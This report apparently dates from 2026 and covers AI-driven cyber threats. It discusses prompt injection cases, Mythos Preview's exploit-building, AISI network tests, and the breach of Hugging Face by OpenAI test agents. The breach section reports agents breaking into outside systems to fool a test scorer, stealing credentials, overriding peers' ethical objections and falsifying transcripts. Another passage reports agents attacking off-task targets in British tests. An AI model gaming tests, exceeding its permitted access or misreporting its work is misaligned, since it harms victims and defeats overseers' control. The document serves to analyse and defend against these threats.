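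Requiring human approval takes up time the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic has said that users of its coding tool approve about 93 per cent of the tool's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

### Incidents so far

Researchers often demonstrate prompt injection attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

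Two better-documented cases did little damage. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, that could have let an attacker extract a company's private data by sending one email. Microsoft fixed it and said it had affected no customers. In February 2026 an intruder published a tampered version of Cline, a popular coding assistant, that installed another AI agent users had not asked for. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The security researcher Adnan Khan had found that text in a public bug report could mislead the AI system sorting Cline's reports and expose the project's credentials. He said somebody had used his finding to get those credentials.

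This record is weak evidence that the harm will stay small. A successful attack can leave the user with a normal-looking answer, as the competition's 8,648 successes did, so some victims will never know. Insurers already have trouble telling when AI played a part in a loss. The incidents also date from a period when many people did not give agents access to their money. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases but before most had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to get most sites protected, even though a complete fix existed.

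A single incident could also grow large. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several companies' models. Microsoft defended Windows by scrambling the code differently on each computer, but that defense has no obvious equivalent when millions of people use the same model.

### The comparison with software security

Safety training teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests and ignore attempts to override its instructions. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that this repeats a mistake from the history of cybersecurity, in which developers add protection to a system they did not design to be secure, then patch it as each new attack appears.

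The closest parallel Williams-King and colleagues draw is with memory corruption. Programs in older languages such as C can let an attacker's data overwrite the program's workings, and such errors make up about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. After decades of patching, the lasting remedy was to prove the code correct or write it in a language that makes these errors impossible. They conclude that defenders cannot win while code and data have no clear boundary. They also note that attacks take far fewer resources to make than defences. One stock phrase worked against OpenAI's models for 22 months.

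The diagnosis also fits language models well, but they have no equivalent remedy. Programmers could switch languages and still write the same programs, whereas nobody has built a general-purpose language model that cannot confuse data with instructions. CaMeL comes closest, by putting a stricter program around an ordinary model. Training is also less reliable than a software patch, because it changes how likely a model is to be misled and does not fix a specific vulnerability. Without extra safeguards, Anthropic's highly capable Mythos 5 failed in 29.7 per cent of browser attacks, while its cheaper Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93 per cent.

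AI is easier to defend than other software in one respect. A company that runs its own model can see attacks as they happen and update the model for every customer at once, while organisations take months to install software patches. OpenAI relies on this advantage when it trains Atlas against newly discovered attacks. Models that people download and run themselves lack this advantage, and they were also the weakest in Kurakin and colleagues' tests.

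Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. The 2026 results only partly support this, since layers of imperfect protection have greatly reduced attackers' success rates. For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, the researchers recommend formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a system stays within set bounds. Engineers can prove that a payment program never exceeds a cap, but the researchers acknowledge that it is much harder to prove that an agent did what its user meant, because nobody has written down human intentions precisely enough.

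They also compare a rogue model that behaves well under testing with malware that goes quiet when it detects an analyst's computer. In that comparison the adversary is the model itself, whereas in prompt injection it is a person who wants money or data, may be caught by the police, and has to get his text in front of the agent. The agent he misleads has no lasting aim of its own, so if its owner deletes the malicious email before the agent reads it, the agent writes the out-of-office reply as asked.

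## Claude Mythos Preview: cheap skilled attacks

Prompt injection turns a victim's own AI system against them. Attackers can also use AI systems to do work that used to need an expert, which weakens the limit that cost places on attacks.

Suppose a criminal earns V from a successful break-in, succeeds with probability s and spends C on each attempt. Attacking pays when

s × V > C

If a skilled team costs $20,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in five, it makes money only from victims who will yield more than $100,000. If software does the same work for $500 an attempt, the threshold falls to $2,500, which makes most small businesses profitable targets. A team can also attack only a limited number of victims a month, while a criminal can run as many copies of a program as he can pay for. Some expenses remain, because somebody still has to negotiate the ransom and launder the money.

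### What the model could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely.

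The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies at once. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost.

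Mythos Preview differed most from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in building working exploits, which is harder than finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave both models Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the barriers that a real browser puts around a hijacked web page, so these were not complete attacks. In another test, Mythos Preview started from published Linux flaws and gained full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000. A skilled researcher has usually needed days or weeks for each such flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

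The model found a flaw in the kind of program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems separate, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Even so, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting access to it.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies could expect their models to gain it too, just from getting better at programming.

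### What selected defenders did with it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The plan was to give defenders a head start before similar models became widely available.

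Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to the update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious.

Volunteer maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of those, judging 91 per cent to be real and 62 per cent to be serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The company's public dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches that day for flaws of every severity, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated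 vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

Anthropic said that maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw and that some don't announce their fixes. But it conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Anthropic's business customers used an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

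Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He may be right, since Anthropic says that public models find large numbers of them. The Firefox comparison tested exploiting vulnerabilities, not finding them, and Anthropic ran it on its own models.

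Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings, about twice the May figure. Anthropic's ledger listed more findings than that as withdrawn or duplicate, which made VulnCheck doubt the company's claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings were real. The ledger and the claim can both be correct, because a duplicate is often a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Still, 202 is far fewer than the thousands that Anthropic announced in April.

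### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model independently. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that ends in complete control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

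AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that this is a real improvement on the earlier version's 3. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so Anthropic was not far ahead of its competitors.

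Both simulations begin after the attacker has got into the network. No defenders are watching, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore don't show whether the model could finish an attack before defenders stopped it. In April AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

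AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI cannot tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

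AISI therefore built harder simulations. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one of them, a network called Zero Energy. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, experts reviewed its defences, and nobody planted a way in. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $150 an hour, $168 would pay for just over an hour of a human expert's work.

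The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* gives lower figures of $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes, which probably describe the fastest run. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the new tests to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

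Zero Energy had automated protection but, again, no people responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter ones. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' defences, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than it intended. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

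Together, the tests are good evidence that expert labour has become much cheaper for an attacker who has removed a model's safeguards and isn't being watched by defenders. They don't show how much protection monitoring adds, though it may add a great deal at a large company with security staff on duty all night.

### The offence-defence balance

Defenders can buy the same skill just as cheaply, so its effect on the steady state depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to do a given amount of harm with what the defender must spend to prevent it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can shift when both sides invest more, even if their relative investment stays the same. Extra investment by both sides can favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

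Searching for vulnerabilities is one of their examples, and simple arithmetic shows why the effect reverses. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The attacker can use the flaws that he has found and the defender has not, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p)

At first, better searching for flaws mostly helps the attacker, because the defender still misses nearly every flaw the attacker finds. Once both search almost perfectly, the defender has already removed the flaws the attacker would find.

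This assumes the defender fixes every flaw he finds. If he fixes only a share f of them, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − f × p) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all he finds | Usable flaws if he fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If f is a half or less, the number never falls, however well both sides search. Mozilla, which fixed all the flaws it reported finding, is near the favourable column. By May, open-source maintainers had fixed 14 per cent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That share should rise as they catch up, but it would have to rise above a half before better searching could help them.

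The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is also doubtful, because they will tend to find the same ones if they use similar models. That helps whoever searches first, which is the best argument for giving defenders early access.

Searching for flaws is only part of cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, collects nine arguments that such conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considers how AI might change each of them. Lohn concludes that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer" and that AI will improve some things for each side, worsen others and leave some unchanged. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI moves the balance than which side is ahead. Even the cost of an offensive operation is uncertain, with published estimates differing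 by a factor of a million.

The arguments he collected in defenders' favor include that attacks take time, that defenders outnumber attackers and that defenders can observe their own networks. The AISI results weaken the first argument, and attackers who can run many copies of a model may no longer be outnumbered. The third argument still stands because the simulations didn't include defenders observing their networks. Attackers also have advantages, including that defenders have more bureaucracy and need to keep their systems working. A model that finds flaws faster removes neither difficulty. A hospital, for example, would still have to test a patch before installing it on the computers in its intensive care unit.

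### The patching race

Since attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw, publishing one starts a race between them and the people installing it. Suppose that the share of machines still unpatched after t days is

e^(−t/30)

An exploit ready on day 20 finds 51 per cent of machines open, and one ready on day 1 finds 97 per cent.

How much faster users must patch to make up for this depends on whether attacks come all at once or gradually. If an attacker can strike every unpatched machine as soon as the exploit is ready, users must patch twenty times as fast to get back to 51 per cent. If attackers work through their victims gradually, it matters more how long machines stay unpatched once the exploit exists. That time averages 15 days per machine when the exploit is ready on day 20, and 29 days when it is ready on day 1. Patching twice as fast brings it back down to 14 days. Ordinary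 crime used to be closer to the gradual case because people had to do the work, but a criminal running thousands of agents at once is closer to the sudden one.

Real delays may be longer than in this example. If the average time to patch is 243 days, as Healey reports, instead of 30, then 29 per cent of machines are still unpatched after the ten months it takes to develop a slow exploit, and almost all are unpatched if the exploit takes three hours.

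Criminals have begun to automate the search for flaws that security updates reveal. The Russian-speaking hackers whom Google described in November had their agents continually compare programs before and after updates, inshe.tv reported. They attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's finding shows that attackers use these methods in practice, which laboratory tests cannot show. It does not establish how many sites the hackers broke into or how much damage they did.

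Serious vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, also became public that month. When software is this widely used, many organisations may need to patch a flaw at once, whoever found it. A large media company can have engineers installing the patch within hours, but a village football club may not know that its website uses PHP.

### The defenders' window

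Officials and companies spent much of 2026 urging defenders to hurry. In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes it as reinforcing what regulators already expected on governance, fixing vulnerabilities, overseeing suppliers and recovering from attacks. The authorities evidently took the threat seriously, since they acted within weeks of the Mythos announcement, but they thought their existing expectations covered it.

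Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more hopeful case in *The Defender's Window* in the summer, after OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company without being told to. He argued that AI may shift the economics of security in the defenders' favour if they act before attackers get equally good tools. Models can now look for obscure weaknesses that no human has time to look for, and OpenAI is training its own to write more secure code. He also expects them to produce mathematical proofs that programs are secure, which has been too much work for people to do for most software.

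His example was his own website, where a public OpenAI model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. This shows that a person with little time can now get competent help cheaply. But the site is a few simple pages, and nobody would be hurt if a repair broke it. Water treatment plant operators have to be much more careful, and they may need the manufacturer's agreement before they change anything.

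Brockman wrote that freely downloadable models were only a few months behind the best ones, and independent testing supports him. AISI found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the newer gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an equivalent would have become available to download between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will match Mythos Preview's jump in capability. Anthropic widened access on 6 October by letting qualifying security professionals apply for its most capable models, including a successor to Mythos Preview.

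OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter, asked every organisation to treat security as urgently as a serious incident already under way. It asked governments to fund defence for hospitals, water utilities and local authorities, and AI companies to provide money, training and access to their models. Dozens of companies signed, including Google and Anthropic. Signing shows that they expect more attacks, but it is weak evidence of how bad the attacks will be, because many of the companies sell security products or the models that attackers might use.

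Critics emphasized this in CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, saw a pattern in which "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". He wanted public money to go first to basics such as backups, divided networks and taking industrial controllers off the public internet. Jake Williams of IANS Research thought the AI companies were also drawing attention away from their own failures to contain their agents. Both objected mainly to who would pay and what would be bought first, and neither denied that AI was changing security. The NCSC's advice on what to buy first is close to McFarlane's.

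### Whether the flaws run out

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and its makers can search for them before anybody else sees the code. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. Security specialists once feared that fuzzers would help attackers. The tools did help attackers, but defenders now routinely use them to protect important open-source code.

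The Firefox case supports this view, and so does AISI's test of its own defences. AISI had several leading models attack a copy of its systems, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Organisations that write their own software, or can update it without anyone's permission, should be able to do the same.

It is harder to tell how many flaws remain. The overlap between two independent searches can provide an estimate. If each finds 100 flaws and 50 of them are the same, the program probably contains about 200. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger could be good news, because they suggest that different people are finding flaws from the same limited set. But VulnCheck's count combines duplicates with withdrawn reports, so it cannot be used for this estimate.

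Programmers also keep adding flaws. If they add 1,000 a year and defenders remove half of the existing flaws each year, the total settles at about 2,000, and doubling the amount of new code doubles that total. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that more than a tenth of AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities. Better checking before release could outweigh this, as Brockman and Anthropic expect, but for now companies are writing more code with AI while still learning to check it.

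The pessimistic view is that some defenders cannot keep up. CSIS names open-source volunteers, small businesses, and water and electricity companies with old control systems. It warns that attackers may move faster than these organisations' existing procedures can handle. AI-run defence has given promising results, but mostly in pilots and controlled tests. Many weaknesses are also not software flaws. For example, an attacker can use an account that nobody closed when an employee left, and no supplier can patch that.

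Both views can be right about different organisations. Firefox may become very hard to attack while a small town's water company stays as vulnerable as it was in 2015 and faces attackers who can now afford to try. Attacks would then shift towards organisations with the least money and the oldest equipment. Many of these are still poor targets for criminals who want payment, but that wouldn't deter an attacker who wants to cause disruption.

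The NCSC's answer is to rely less on patches. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advised them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, disconnect whatever does not need the internet, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. This approach relies on restricted exposure and recovery to compensate as the cost of attacking protects organisations less.

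The advice is harder to follow when the public needs a system to stay online. In late November, attackers reportedly using AI hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state benefits. TRT Haber reported that the government had not named anyone responsible. On the fifth day, many of the department's online services were still down, and millions of claimants could not use them.

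## The Hugging Face breach: AI agents as intruders

In the attacks described so far, people chose the targets, even when AI did much of the work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it the "first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". Anthropic disclosed two weeks later that its own models had broken into outside organisations in tests going back to April, so the Hugging Face breach was not the first to happen. It is the best documented, since the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts.

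### The timeline

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to 12 May. During training, agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the resulting security problem in July did not understand what it meant. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took down an internal server. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day new agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

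On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Early on Saturday 11 July the agents began reading files on Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon they were running their own programs there. They spread to more of the company's systems overnight. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including those that had coordinated the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

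Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents had done it. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the same attack had affected OpenAI. The timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains why some accounts date OpenAI's discovery to 19 July and others to 20 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, which meant that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

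On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published an independent one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the researchers' six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details, though they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked.

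They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the exchange. Of the 533 agents active on the exchange at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent took part in the attack.

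### The damage, by each account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. According to a later account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content that the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the tests the agents were taking. The agents also read technical records of customers' search queries.

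OpenAI's account shows that the agents could have gone much further. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. The timeline in the same post describes a more serious breach, in which the agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters of servers and took credentials from four regions. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also put some of the private test data into a public dataset.

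OpenAI wrote that the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. That statement covers only OpenAI's own customers, not its internal systems. By 19 July, agents had full administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

The agents also took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Modal said the platform itself was not compromised, and that OpenAI later acknowledged limited use of four accounts on outside services. The independent investigators did not examine the extent of the damage, so these claims come from companies describing their own failures. The reports agree that the agents copied data and stole credentials but did not destroy Hugging Face's systems, which makes the breach far milder than NotPetya.

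### What the agents were after

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents with impossible tasks rarely gave up and instead looked for another way to pass.

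Within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's summary of the *Brief independent investigation* (2026). They did not simply submit it because, after reading the research paper that introduced the test, they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks on the first evening without the attack.

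Early reports gave a simpler motive. In late July Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Dubach notes that a later correction to the public record replaced strong wording about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections. The motive affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants to steal them, but an agent trying to avoid a penalty may respond to stricter-looking checks by working harder to defeat them.

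The evidence about motive comes from about 1,300 transcripts that include the reasoning the models wrote before they acted. In one, an agent noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and continued. A second agent stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to join, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person.

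Investigators have good reasons to be cautious about these records. People could not read so much material in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsified entries they found were obvious trials, and they would have been less likely to notice skilful ones. They could not question the experimental model, and the reasons a model writes down can differ from the ones it acts on.

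Nobody has established whether the agents would have done something worse if it had helped them. According to The Decoder, METR had listed this among the questions an independent inquiry should answer, but the agreement with OpenAI left it out.

### Which of the seven limits held

An attacker's interest in keeping its victim working did not restrain the agents. DarkSide needed Colonial Pipeline to survive so that it could pay, but the agents had no stake in Hugging Face's future. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is evidence of indifference, which protects a victim only until damage becomes useful to the attacker. One of the main coordinating agents pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's servers also supplied the programs used in the test, in which case the agents could have swapped in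 easier ones. It dropped the idea when others found no connection. If they had found one, they would have had a reason to alter the company's live systems.

Cost did little to limit the attack. No criminal gang could assemble 700 skilled hackers on a Saturday to attack one company. Fortune reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions recorded against Hugging Face failed, but failures matter little when each attempt is cheap. The attack used a great deal of computing, but OpenAI paid for it, so cost limited an agent only when its budget ran out.

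Punishment did not deter the agents, and nobody has yet punished OpenAI. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the breach with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got loose, whose author was convicted under that law. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. A prosecution might change how AI companies run their tests, but it would affect the agents only through those changes. The only penalty that visibly influenced the agents was disqualification by the scorer, which led them to attack more systems.

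Punishment could also fall on the wrong party or set off a larger conflict. Schneier thought the same attack would have been an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. For nine days after the intrusion began, nobody could have told a government that the attacker was a runaway test.

The agents seriously damaged the security of only one outside company, so independence held among the victims. But Hugging Face supplies models and software to many others, much as the maker of M.E.Doc did in Ukraine, and the agents had credentials that let them change some users' content. They apparently did not use these credentials to plant anything harmful, so the breach did not test whether organisations that download from Hugging Face would have failed together. The attackers did not act independently, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The agents could build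 on each other's discoveries, which turned hundreds of limited attempts into one large attack.

Hugging Face recovered successfully by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. It also used AI systems to read its logs, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's first recovery, between 5 and 8 July, failed. OpenAI repaired the server and fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about, but it did not understand what the agents had been doing and then ran more of them on the repaired system. Maersk took a similar risk when it restored its old directory after NotPetya.

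Restricted exposure failed at OpenAI, where the isolated test environment was the main barrier. It also failed in part at Hugging Face, where agents moved from one data-processing machine to several clusters. OpenAI thinks stronger restrictions would have helped. In tests after the incident, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. If that ratio had applied in July, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. Seven might have failed without the others, but a single agent found the credentials used to start the attack.

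OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It had not used such monitoring on these tests. The estimate probably makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to train its monitors to catch this behaviour.

As far as anyone knows, none of the AI systems defending Hugging Face sided with the intruders, although safety filters limited which models staff could use. AI systems helped detect the intrusion by picking out the important warnings from many routine ones. But when staff gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. Hugging Face did not need help from a copy of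 the attacking model, but OpenAI's investigators did, which is why they worried about being misled.

### Defence, luck and a narrow aim

The agents had some access to Hugging Face from about 04:40 UTC on 11 July and were running code on its servers from about 16:00. Most stopped at about 01:30 the next morning, so hundreds of agents had deep access for about nine and a half hours. An attacker trying to destroy systems would have had ample time, since NotPetya was disabling Maersk's machines within minutes of getting in.

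Hugging Face's defenders did not stop most of the agents. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, since so many finished together, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until eight days later, so the process was not a response to it. The defenders removed the remaining agents, cancelled the stolen credentials and made sure nothing harmful had got into the public software. This made it harder for anyone to return and cut short an intrusion that was already shrinking.

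The agents' narrow aim better explains the lack of sabotage. They were trying to get a test score and looked for data connected with the test, so they left most of what they could reach alone. This pattern might be fairly common, because developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that misbehaves to finish one may have no use for anything unrelated to it.

But a narrow aim limits harm only if the agent can pursue it without damaging anything important. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July was a side effect of agents overloading a shared server, and an agent equally determined to complete a payment could cause one at a bank. The aim also has to stay narrow. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. It called the incident a "warning shot".

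### Other incidents in 2026

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) wrote on 3 December that four AI companies had disclosed about 30 incidents involving their agents, while he had counted over 80. He is an executive at a security company, which has an interest in a high count, and his total depends on what he includes. His main complaint is about delay, and the table's figures for the delays in the Australian, Google and police cases come from him. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic case in July, and The Next Web reported the British tests in September.

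| Incident | Date in 2026 | Discovery | Damage or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, after about 2 days; OpenAI made the link after 9 | Five customer datasets, search records and credentials |
| OpenAI agents inside OpenAI | 13–19 July | OpenAI, after 6 days | Administrator control of a research cluster |
| Anthropic models in misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Three organisations; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
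| Australian Medicare portal | 2026 | Australia learned of it after 84 days | A government health service |
| Google's Gemini | 2026 | A delay of about 4 months | Three companies |
| False tip to police | 2026 | Nobody noticed for 72 days | Police received a false report |
| GPT-6 Astra in UK AI Security Institute tests | Reported 28 September | The institute, during testing | None, because the targets were simulated |

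Hugging Face found its intruders far sooner than most of the other intrusions were discovered, but it is a technology company that was already using AI to monitor its systems. A small organisation might never notice an agent that looked around and left. The known cases therefore probably over-represent victims with good monitoring and developers willing to search their own records.

The British tests are the only ones in the table that measure how often a model misbehaves. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the more capable model, so at least in this test, greater capability did not reduce misbehaviour.

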